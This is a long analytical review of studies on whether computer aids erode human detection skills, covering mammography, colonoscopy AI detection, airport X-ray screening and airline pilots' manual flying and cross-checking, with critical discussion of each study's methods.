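The volunteers in this kind of experiment are not radiologists, so researchers choose targets to suit them. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, for example, hid 12 cancers among 200 mammograms and used only cancers that an untrained person could easily distinguish after looking straight at them. A miss therefore mostly means that the person never looked in the right place or gave up too soon. The task isolates searching fairly well, but it doesn't test the expert judgement that a radiologist might lose.

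Results for actual radiologists are less reassuring. Patient Care Online's *mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* compares radiologists reading with and without CADe. They found about the same share of cancers that appeared within a year, 63.2% without the computer and 62% with it. But of the cancers the computer left unmarked, they found 37.4% without its help and only 30.1% with it. This looks like automation bias, with radiologists treating the absence of a mark as a reason to pass the image. It can't be a lasting loss of skill, since radiologists found more of these cancers when they read without the marks.

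### Eye movements during colonoscopy

Endoscopists search video of the bowel for growths called polyps. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) recorded the eye movements of 21 people with different amounts of colonoscopy experience as they watched 29 short videos. Everyone watched each video twice, once with computer-aided detection and once without, for a total of 1,218 viewings.

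The software spotted polyps faster than the people did, but people using it weren't significantly faster than people without it. Those using it misinterpreted normal bowel lining more often. Their eyes also travelled a shorter distance over the screen, which *Author commentary on Joel Troya et al* (2022) suggests could lead to deskilling.

Shorter eye travel could be a bad sign. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, a review of 19 studies, links looking more at the edges of the screen and of the bowel with finding more growths.

 

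In one of those studies, 18 endoscopists wore eye-tracking glasses for two minutes while withdrawing the instrument, and those who looked more at the outer parts of the picture tended to have higher polyp detection rates. But this is a correlation, and experienced endoscopists look at the edges more anyway. Shorter eye travel could also mean that people looked straight at the software's box, as intended.

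The videos also leave out part of the job, since viewers can't steer the endoscope to check behind a fold when they suspect something is there. Troya and colleagues showed that people look around less while the software is on. They did not test whether people still look around less when the software is switched off after weeks of use.

### Screeners and misplaced alarms

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 working airport screeners on realistic colour X-ray images. The screeners had up to 15 seconds to decide whether a bag contained a bomb, a gun or a knife. A simulated explosives detector drew a red frame around suspicious material. It framed 75% of the bombs and gave 32 wrong alarms. For one group of screeners, all the wrong alarms were on harmless bags. For a second group, all were miscues, in which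 the frame marked something innocent while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the bag. The third group had half of each.

Screeners who got miscues had a detection rate for knives about 8 percentage points lower. The drop was smaller for guns, which are larger and easier to recognise. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a miscue may lead a screener to stop searching for anything else. Response times were about the same in all three groups, which gives that idea little support, although screeners could have spent time on the frame instead of the rest of the bag.

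The screeners in every group found between 90% and 93% of the bombs. The detector put a frame around only 75%, so the screeners must have found at least 60% of the bombs it missed. They also rejected most of the wrong alarms. Huegli and colleagues take this as evidence against complacency and remark that screeners can hardly become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms are correct.

That is convincing for this detector, but it may not apply to a better one. The earlier flight experiments suggest that people stop checking when an aid behaves consistently and they have other work to do. These screeners had only one task, and their detector was often wrong, which they could learn from 66 practice images with feedback. Every group also had the detector, so the experiment doesn't show how many knives they would have found without it. The final analysis covered 99 screeners, after the researchers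 excluded six with incomplete results and seven with unusually low detection rates. Those seven might have included any screeners who had come to rely on the detector too much.

Threats also appeared in nearly a quarter of the test images, compared with about 2% to 4% at real airport checkpoints, even counting fictional threats and covert tests. Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm when threats are rarer. They recommend sending every bag with an explosives alarm to a second search and having the screener still check the image for other weapons.

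### Whether the laboratory is too dull

A sceptic could attribute many of these results to boredom. Volunteers watch simple displays with nothing at stake, so their attention is likely to wander, whereas professionals have more interesting work and know that a miss could kill someone.

The 1993 flight experiment is the best evidence against boredom as the explanation. When people only had to monitor the engines, surely the dullest version of the task, they caught the automation's failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. They began to miss failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel. If boredom were the cause, they should have missed more when they were only monitoring. A busy endoscopist or pilot may therefore be more at risk of this kind of lapse than a bored volunteer.

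The objection is stronger for the stakes. Even Huegli's screeners, who took part during working hours at their normal pay, knew that no aircraft depended on their answers. Laboratories also usually set the pace, while the English mammogram readers chose their own and kept finding the same share of cancers. On the other hand, experiments include far more targets than real work does, because experimenters need enough of them to measure detection. That should make people more alert than they are at work, so it isn't clear whether laboratory results overstate or understate how well people monitor on the job.

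### An hour compared with a year

None of these experiments lasted long enough to detect skill decay. At Tatel and Ackerman's average rate of decay for accuracy, two hours without any practice would reduce accuracy by about 0.0002 standard deviations, which is too little for any test to measure. The large changes in these experiments must have other causes, which would also affect people who work with an aid for months.

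Most of the volunteers had also learned the task that day and had no professional skill to lose, so their results can show how an aid affects attention but not how it affects ten years of experience. Several of the experiments also assume that an aid has no lasting effect. Troya and colleagues had the same people watch with and without the software and attributed the difference to the software. If using it had changed how people searched afterwards, some of that change would have carried over into the unaided viewings and reduced the difference.

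Trust in automation may take longer than an afternoon to develop. A volunteer who meets several failures in the first hour learns to expect them. A screener might go a year without noticing a failure and end up checking much less than anyone in these experiments, or might see one serious failure and check everything for months. A brief change in monitoring might also become a habit if the same person repeats it every working day, but a two-hour session can't show that.

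The short experiments affect how to interpret a longer study. If screeners who have used a detector for a year find fewer threats on their first morning without it, some of that drop could come from the criterion for reporting a threat that they had set when threats were very rare. Wolfe's results suggest that this part of the drop should disappear over a few hundred bags if threats become more common, whereas a lost perceptual skill should take much longer to return.

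## Simulator tests of airline pilots

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, so they can show its effects over years instead of hours. Researchers can also test them in a simulator with the automation switched off. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports the most informative test of this kind. Its 16 pilots could still fly a Boeing 747 by hand reasonably well but had much more trouble keeping track of where it was. They noticed almost every instrument failure, yet many did not check the suspect instrument against the others.

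Casner's team started from a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch and two co-workers trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls, but mental skills such as remembering procedures and picturing the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly. Airline pilots fly regularly, and their procedures require them to check what the automation is doing. Casner and colleagues wanted to know whether that checking preserves these mental skills.

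### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747

The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, nearly three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a stored route and moves on to each new leg by itself. They came to NASA's simulator for about five hours and flew to Memphis, an airport most of them didn't know. The copilot, who worked for the researchers, did whatever the pilot asked but never pointed out a problem.

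To test hand control, the researchers compared autopilot with two kinds of manual flying. In one, pilots followed a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. In the other, they flew on "raw data", working out what to do from the basic instruments. During the arrival, pilots missed 8% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots on autopilot, compared with 15% to 23% when flying manually. They missed 2% of their assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet on autopilot, compared with 10% when flying manually.

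Casner and colleagues concluded that these skills were rusty but largely intact, even though only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. That conclusion is reasonable, but it relies partly on finding no statistically significant differences during the arrival, and a test of 16 pilots could easily miss a real difference. During the missed approach, a busier phase in which pilots climb away without landing, they missed 38% of their speed targets in one of the manual conditions. The researchers also inferred how well pilots scanned their instruments from how well they flew, without recording where they looked.

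The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons on the ground instead of by computer. All of them had learned to do this in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the radio correctly and fifteen reached the beacon, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. After that, seven were off by at least two nautical miles in judging where to abandon the approach, three went below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading as they climbed away. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot made none of these errors. Most of the serious errors happened because pilots did not check the chart again to see where they were and what came next.

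### Noticing a fault and checking it

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced three such failures. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Strayed or nearly stalled | Worked out the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
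| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Pilots spoke up in 47 of 48 cases. But the paper's abstract lists recognising failures among the tasks that caused more problems, so a reader could easily conclude that the pilots had stopped noticing failures. Casner was clearer in Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014), where he said the pilots had "pretty good awareness of problems" but a weaker process for troubleshooting.

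The pilots ran into trouble after they had noticed the faults. All five who did not look at another altimeter strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, the pilots had no correct reading to check against, and 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Eight set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their regular training did no better, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

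The 47 detections probably overstate how well the pilots monitored. Casner and colleagues counted who spoke up but did not report how soon. Twelve pilots followed the lagging altimeter until they were far enough off altitude to trigger an alert, and some of them may have noticed the fault only then. The pilots also faced three failures in a day, far more than they meet at work, and people in a simulator expect something to break.

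Still, the difference between scanning and awareness matters for monitoring. A pilot scanning instruments reads a fixed set of dials, but to notice that the aircraft is in the wrong place, the pilot also needs to know where it should be by then. A pilot can therefore check all the right dials and miss the problem. If the same is true of other jobs, people could do well on a test of whether they look in the usual places even after they have stopped asking whether what they see makes sense.

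But Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they could not show that anyone had got worse. A third of pilots might have failed to check the second altimeter even before they first used a flight management computer.

### Wandering thoughts

About every two minutes, a researcher asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else to do with the flight, or something unrelated. When the pilots used the autopilot, 20% of their thoughts were unrelated to the flight. The share was about 12% when they steered by the flight director and 7% when they flew on raw data. In the navigation test, the share was 20% with the flight management computer and 5% without it.

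Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). These estimates are imprecise because they come from 16 pilots, and the true correlation for navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Mind-wandering was not significantly correlated with how well pilots held course, altitude and speed.

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they use the time that automation frees to follow the flight, and gradually lose them if they think about something else. According to a Flight Safety Foundation summary, a companion study from the same simulator sessions found that pilots' minds sometimes wandered in uneventful periods, when designers had hoped they would plan ahead.

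The explanation is plausible, but thoughts reported on one day can't show what a pilot has been doing for years. Some people may be less attentive, and would daydream and make mistakes in any aircraft. The low figure of 5% supports the idea of a longer-lasting problem, because pilots made the navigation errors with the computer off, when their minds were hardly wandering. Daydreaming during the test is therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors. Either the pilots had forgotten how to keep track of their position, or they had got out of the habit of asking themselves where they were, or they had never been very good at it.

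Automation affects where pilots look as well as what they think about. In *Effects of the Automation Level on Gaze Behavior*, Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues tested professional airline pilots in a full flight simulator. With more automation, the pilots flew better and had a lower workload, but they spent less time looking at important flight readings. Like the eye-movement findings from colonoscopy videos, this result describes people only while they are using the aid.

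### Hand flying depends on recent practice

Most other simulator tests of airline pilots have measured how well they fly by hand. For *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009; journal version with colleagues, 2010), Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots after their regular licence check. The pilots had to fly an approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down, without the autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. Low cloud then hid the runway, so they had to climb away. Examiners rated 78% as good and 22% as tolerable but noticeably weaker, although none had failed the licence check.

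Total flying hours had no significant link with performance. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month (the range was zero to ten) held their airspeed more steadily, with a correlation of 0.44 after allowing for total hours. Ebbatson used more than 70 measures of performance, so about four would look significant by chance. Recent manual approaches were linked to 12 of the measures. Long-term experience in less automated aircraft was linked to six, all of which described how pilots moved the controls rather than how accurately they flew.

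However, better pilots may choose to disconnect the autopilot more often. It is harder for pilots to change fleets from one month to the next. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach on raw data. The short-haul pilots made 16 or 17 landings a month and the long-haul pilots only two or three. Long-haul pilots followed the approach path less accurately, and fleet predicted accuracy better than any other factor in the study. Recent practice mattered more than total experience or time since flight school.

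The paper's subtitle attributes the erosion of these skills to automation, but the comparison does not establish that. A pilot who lands only twice a month would get little landing practice even without an autopilot. Like Ebbatson, Haslbeck and Hoermann also compared different pilots rather than tracking the same pilots' skills over time.

Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) described an analysis of ordinary flights at one large airline, in which 30% of pilots overused the rudder, in a repeated back-and-forth pattern, after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Some pilots avoid practising manual flying because they are afraid of triggering alerts in the airline's flight data monitoring. The 30% figure gives some indication of how common poor technique is, but without earlier data it can't show whether the problem has grown.

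### Planning with and without the computer

To find out whether automation causes a decline, researchers need to decide who uses it. Volz (2018), in *Cognitive skill degradation*, did this with students who had never planned a flight, 46 of whom completed the experiment. They learned to calculate headings, speeds, distances and fuel with a circular slide rule, and trained until they got every practice question right. Volz then assigned them at random to three groups and tested them five times, two weeks apart. Everyone used the slide rule in the first and last tests. In between, one group kept using it, another alternated between it and a tablet app that did the same calculations, and the third used only the app.

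| Tool in the middle three tests | Correct in first test | Correct in last test | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| Alternating | 83% | 47% | 36 |
| App | 77% | 37% | 40 |

The students who had used only the app lost twice as many points as those who had kept practising, and they found the last test more demanding than the first. Volz assigned the groups at random, so the difference is good evidence that using the app did not maintain the skill. The slide-rule group's scores fell between the first two tests and then levelled off. These students had probably not learned the method thoroughly, and nobody told them which answers they got wrong.

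In each group, performance fell more between the first slide-rule test and the next when the gap between them was longer. The app sessions apparently did not work as practice for the slide rule. But no group stopped flight planning entirely for the eight weeks, so the experiment can't show whether working with an aid is worse for a skill than a complete break.

Calculating fuel is connected to detecting a rare signal, though they are different tasks. Volz also interviewed experienced pilots and flight instructors, who preferred to let a computer do the exact calculation and check the answer against their own rough estimate. Suppose a trip needs about 20 gallons of fuel, and a typing mistake makes the computer give 12. A pilot who can still estimate will probably notice the error, but one who has lost that skill has no reason to question the number, however carefully they look at it.

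### Pilots who had stopped flying

Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024), working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, looked more closely at these mental skills in *Cognitive Skill Degradation*. They tested 24 airline pilots on a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight were current, eight had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had last flown 12 to 24 months earlier. The study therefore measured the effect of time away from flying, not of years of working with automation.

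Pilots who had been away for more than a year seemed to collect and combine information slightly less often. In one scenario, an air traffic controller asked for a change to the climb, and pilots who had been away took about five to eight seconds longer to act. They had also forgotten much about the automation, such as which page of the flight management computer held a particular figure or how to select a mode. They remembered the general principles of how the aircraft flew, and their recall improved during the session. These findings are tentative because each group had only four pilots per aircraft type.

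Eleven of the pilots who had been away came back five months later. Two of them forgot to set the autopilot to follow the radio beam that leads to the runway. One noticed in time, but the other flew through the beam without realising until the controller asked about it. Four pilots let a checklist, a briefing or a conversation distract them from monitoring the descent. These lapses closely resemble missed signals, but they were few, and Lubold and colleagues included no equipment failures for the pilots to detect.

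When a controller told the crew to enter a holding pattern, half of the 24 pilots programmed it incorrectly, but those who had been away did no worse than those who were current. Without the current pilots for comparison, the researchers might have mistaken a common difficulty for lost skill. The navigation errors Casner found could also reflect a common difficulty, since he had no comparison group of pilots who still used radio beacons regularly.

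### Pilots overestimate what they can still do

In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) compared the simulator performance of 30 US airline pilots with their opinions of their own skills. Every pilot agreed that they could handle an engine failure on takeoff, an instrument approach and a missed approach on raw data, and 53% agreed strongly. They then flew five manoeuvres in the simulator without a briefing. An examiner graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, where 4 met the standard for an airline transport licence. Average grades ranged from below 2.4 for holding to 3.2 for takeoff. Pilots' opinions of their skills did not correlate with their grades.

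In Gillen's survey, 79% of pilots agreed at least somewhat that their basic instrument skills had declined, and 77% of Ebbatson's pilots thought that flying a highly automated aircraft had weakened their manual flying. Pilots apparently know that their skills have declined but underestimate how much.

Gillen takes the low grades as evidence of a decline, because the pilots must once have had these skills. But some of the gap may arise because people prepare for a licence test, whereas these pilots had no briefing and had to fly in a way that their airlines rarely train or encourage. Gillen also found no significant difference between pilots of wide-body aircraft and pilots of narrow-body aircraft, who land much more often. This seems to conflict with Haslbeck and Hoermann's result, but with 12 pilots in one group and 18 in the other, Gillen could easily have missed a moderate difference.

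Lubold and colleagues noticed a similar overconfidence. Some pilots described doing things they had not done, and one who had been away for more than a year admitted to having "the comfort and confidence but not the performance". The cockpit felt familiar, and the pilot had taken that to mean they could still fly well. People who work beside automation will probably find a loss of skill even harder to notice, because the automation keeps the results good. Asking staff whether they need a refresher is therefore a poor way to decide who gets one.

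### What carries over to rare signals

The pilot studies measured different abilities, and few of them followed the same people over time.

| Study | What it measured | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | Hand control, scanning (indirectly), awareness of position, detection of faults | The same pilots with and without automation, on one day |
| Ebbatson | Hand control | Pilots with more or less manual practice |
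| Haslbeck and Hoermann | Hand control | Short-haul and long-haul pilots |
| Gillen | Hand control on raw data | A licensing standard |
| Volz | Calculation | The same students over eight weeks, in random groups |
| Lubold and colleagues | Awareness and gathering information | Current and lapsed pilots, with 11 retested after five months |

Only Casner and colleagues planted faults for pilots to find, and the pilots noticed nearly all of them. These studies therefore provide no direct evidence that years of working with automation make professionals worse at noticing rare signals. But the good result isn't very reassuring, because cockpit faults tend to become obvious. A pilot who trusts a bad altimeter eventually hears an alert, while an endoscopist who misses a growth may get no such warning. Casner and colleagues also did not report false alarms, so nobody can calculate d′.

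The results for hand control apply least to screeners, because looking for a knife involves no steering. But they cast some doubt on the idea that long experience protects a skill. Ebbatson's most experienced pilots flew no better than the others, and what pilots had done in the past month mattered more. If searching for targets works the same way, a screener with ten years of experience could still need regular practice without the detector.

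The failure to cross-check seems the most relevant to other jobs. When an altimeter or heading indicator was faulty, pilots had a correct reading elsewhere in the cockpit, but in a third of cases nobody saw them look at it or heard them mention it. This looks like a lapse in the habit of looking, or in knowing what to do once something seems wrong. The pilots had not lost perceptual skill, since they could certainly have read the correct instrument. A radiologist or screener could have the same problem and still score well on a test of identifying suspicious spots that are already marked.

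## Colonoscopy before and after AI detection

Colonoscopy is the closest thing to a field test of whether an aid erodes a person's own ability to notice things. The doctor pushes a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then searches the lining while pulling the camera back out, looking mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer if not removed. Many clinics now run computer-aided detection on the live video, and a few research teams have checked how well the same doctors search when the software is off, with conflicting results. Polish doctors found adenomas in fewer patients with the software off within about three months of getting it. Japanese doctors showed no such decline over three years, and neither did Norwegian doctors who stopped using the software after some months.

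The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Health services track it because patients whose doctors have a high ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer or die of it.

### Nineteen Polish endoscopists

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in November and December 2021. The centres were in a trial in which the software came on automatically only on some dates, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction, over about three months each. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors got used to the software.

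The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. The study covers 1,443 of their unaided examinations. Before they started using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, an ADR of 28.4%. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The true fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms and for which doctor did the examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69).

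Other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, possibly by chance. Advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal and likelier to become cancer, stayed level at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. The doctors found six cancers before and eight after. If they were missing more growths than they used to, these were apparently mostly smaller ones, although there were too few advanced adenomas to rule out a fall of almost half in their detection rate.

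The most puzzling result is the ADR with AI in those same later months, which was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the doctors had achieved without it in the autumn. The gap could be chance, but the same device had raised ADR by about a fifth in a randomised trial, so the rate should have gone up. Perhaps something else that winter lowered detection both with and without AI. Or the doctors may have become less thorough even when the software was running, and the software could not fully compensate because it can only mark a growth that the camera has in view.

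### What else changed that winter

The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. Neither change can explain much of the fall in the ADR. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by almost 30 percentage points to lower the ADR by six. Men have more adenomas than women, so the extra men should have raised the ADR by about half a point.

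Differences in the reasons for the examinations are harder to dismiss. The records lacked a reason for 37% of the patients. On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have differed from those examined in the autumn in ways that age and sex don't capture. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, expects some confounding of this kind to remain, and adds that the paper doesn't make clear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

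The suspension may also have made the doctors busier. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that tired or hurried doctors could find fewer growths for reasons unrelated to AI. The obvious check is withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the scope, but the researchers had no data on it. This is probably the most serious gap in the study, since shorter inspections would explain lower detection both with and without the software.

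The doctors may not have been twice as busy, though. The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations to the earlier period. Independent clinics rarely match so closely, so it looks as if someone collected about 200 from each, although the paper describes no such target. If that happened, the totals for the two periods are a poor guide to workload.

Another possible explanation is regression to the mean. A centre that has a lucky quarter will usually do worse in the next one, whether or not it buys new equipment. The later figures in this table are calculated from the totals in the paper.

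| Centre | ADR before | ADR after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that luck may be part of the reason. The doctors show the same pattern. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men's from 25.2% to 22.4%. It is hard to see why software would harm women's searching five times as much as men's, but if the women's high starting rate was partly luck, a larger fall would be expected.

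Still, regression to the mean explains the variation in the centres' declines better than it explains the average decline. The centres weren't chosen for having a high ADR that autumn, so the ADR should have risen at unlucky centres about as much as it fell at lucky ones, but it rose at none. The bigger concern is how much the result depends on Centre 3. Without it, the ADR falls from 24.7% to 20.2%, a drop that is not statistically significant in a simple test.

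The study had no comparison group of similar centres working without AI over the same months. Such a group would have settled many of these questions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that evidence of this quality can't establish how large or lasting any harm is. The Polish team seem to agree, since they described their work as "hypothesis-generating" when replying to letters about their paper.

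### Too soon for disuse

Even if the fall was real and AI caused it, the doctors hadn't stopped searching unaided. In the later period, 648 of the 1,382 examinations (47%) were unaided, or about 34 per doctor, compared with 42 before. The 400 examinations that the researchers left out probably included some unaided ones too, so the doctors may have done about as much unaided searching as before. This doesn't fit the word "deskilling" in the paper's title, which suggests that they lost an ability because they stopped using it, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators.

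The timing doesn't fit skill loss either. At Tatel and Ackerman's average rate of decline, accuracy would fall by about a quarter of a standard deviation after three months without practice. Doctors with decades of practice who still searched unaided in about half of their examinations should have lost much less. Osmani similarly asked whether doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill so fast or had just changed their habits.

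A change of habit could happen that quickly. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software's box and kept waiting on days without AI. Budzyń and colleagues note that this is consistent with Troya's finding that people's eyes travel less with the software on. Their own explanation is that reliance on AI leaves doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, which describes a drop in effort rather than a lost ability. Others attribute the decline to skill reallocation, in which doctors move their attention to parts of the job that the software doesn't do. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve unaided skills. The study didn't record where the doctors looked or how long they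 took, so it can't support one of these explanations over another.

### What the detection rate leaves out

Even a perfectly controlled fall in ADR would be hard to interpret, because ADR depends on the patients as well as the doctor. It is roughly the product of two proportions:

ADR = share of patients who have an adenoma × share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one

Suppose 40% of patients have an adenoma and the doctor finds at least one in 71% of those patients. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is then 28.4%. The ADR would drop to 22.4% if the doctor's success rate fell to 56%, or if it stayed at 71% but only 31.5% of patients had an adenoma. Nobody knows how many of the Polish patients had one, because the only evidence is what the doctors found.

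A doctor who overlooks more adenomas should also find fewer of them in patients who have several. But among patients with at least one, the Polish doctors found an average of 1.91 before AI and 1.92 after. This is weak evidence that fewer patients had adenomas, because the averages are imprecise and the true average could have risen or fallen by about a third of an adenoma.

ADR also doesn't measure false alarms. The doctor removes anything suspicious, but only growths that a pathologist confirms as adenomas or cancers count, so removing a harmless polyp doesn't affect the score. A doctor who became stricter about which doubtful growths to remove would have a lower ADR. Researchers could check for this change among the mammogram readers by calculating d′, but they can't calculate d′ from ADR.

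The number of harmless polyps that doctors remove could serve as a rough substitute for the false-alarm rate, and it rises when they use AI. HealthDay's *Computer-Aided Detection Colonoscopies Tied to Improved Adenoma Detection Rate* reports a pooled analysis of trials in which doctors using the software removed almost two extra harmless polyps per ten colonoscopies. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, puts the increase at about 11% to 39%. A stricter criterion would be a good explanation for why the Polish doctors removed fewer adenomas on their unaided days if they also removed fewer harmless polyps, but a poor one if they removed just as many harmless polyps. The paper doesn't give these numbers.

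ADR has two further limits as a measure of how well doctors search. It counts a patient with five adenomas the same as a patient with one, so a doctor's ADR doesn't fall if they search less carefully after finding the first. The Polish team also left out sessile serrated lesions, which are flat, easily missed growths that can become cancer by a different route. Levartovsky and Kopylov raised these lesions as a particular concern in another of the letters, and the Polish team agreed that the loss might be greater for them because spotting them takes more mental effort. If doctors are becoming less careful in how they look, ADR may therefore exclude the lesions where the decline is greatest.

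### Three years in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The 53 endoscopists worked both with and without the software throughout, much as the Polish doctors did.

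The researchers excluded about 70% of almost 19,000 patients, including people with known polyps and those whose endoscopist was a novice. They then matched the rest on their characteristics, which left 2,356 examinations with the software and 2,356 without. To follow performance over time, they plotted a running total of how far results were above or below an expected rate, called a cumulative sum, in which a lasting change in skill changes the slope of the line.

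Endoscopists whose adenoma detection rate was 25% or above before the software arrived, the "high detectors", improved over the three years even in examinations without the software. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change without it.

The improvement among high detectors is more convincing than it first appears. The researchers selected them for their high scores, so some had probably been lucky, and luck alone should have lowered the group's later scores, but they rose. The low detectors' results are less reassuring for the same reason. Some had presumably been unlucky and should have improved by chance, so the group's unchanged scores could hide a small loss.

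The study also can't show that the software caused the improvement. Endoscopists can get better over three years for many reasons, and the study had no comparison group because every doctor had access to AI. If doctors at a similar centre without AI had improved even more, the Japanese result would suggest mild harm. A brief dip in the first few months, the only period the Polish study covers, would also be hard to see in a three-year trend.

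An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists, but noted that the research team included people who had developed the software. It also wrongly said that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, when that study had no inexperienced doctors.

### A dispute about advanced growths

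In February 2026 the journal *Endoscopy* published an exchange about the Japanese data. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that doctors had found more of the dangerous growths when they worked without the software, and had found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. They suggested that the software draws doctors' attention to tiny, trivial growths and away from serious ones.

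In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answered that the numbers were small. Doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas and 31 cancers without the software, compared with 72 and 16 with it. The overall rate of advanced growths did not differ significantly, at 4.7% and 4.1%. The cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, too large for a doctor to overlook because of a box elsewhere on the screen. The team thought it more likely that the two groups of patients had differed in some way that matching did not account for.

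The reply is more convincing, partly for a reason neither side mentions. The published percentages for high-grade adenomas are 4.6% without the software and 3.0% with it, but 79 and 72 out of 2,356 patients would be 3.4% and 3.1%, which are nearly the same. The published figures fit much better as shares of all the growths removed, about 1,700 without the software and 2,400 with it. Because the software helps doctors find many more small growths, serious ones make up a smaller share of the total even if doctors find just as many of them. A gap remains for cancers and is still worth investigating. With groups of equal size, though, a split as uneven as 31 to 16 would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the evidence is much weaker than the published probability of 0.1% suggests.

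Randomised trials give the distraction theory little support. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 22 trials in which doctors found advanced growths in 12.7% of patients when they used the software and 11.5% when they did not. A 2026 trial, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found about the same number of advanced adenomas with and without the software.

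The exchange was about colonoscopies done with the software on, so it doesn't affect the finding that unaided detection held up. Henry and East also made a point that matters for unaided skill. They think ADR predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. Software that adds tiny growths to the count can raise a doctor's ADR without making the inspection more thorough. A clinic that tracks only its overall ADR could therefore see it rise while its doctors were looking less carefully.

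### Australian and Veterans data

Larger and more ordinary datasets exist, but they record how many adenomas clinics found after introducing AI, not how well the doctors could do without it. Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues (2026), in *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy*, compared 636 colonoscopies from before a Melbourne hospital introduced the software with 386 from after. Doctors could choose whether to use it, and nobody had logged when they did, so the researchers relied on the nurses' memory. The nurses recalled that two of the seven endoscopists always used it, four used it for between half and nearly all of their examinations, and one never did.

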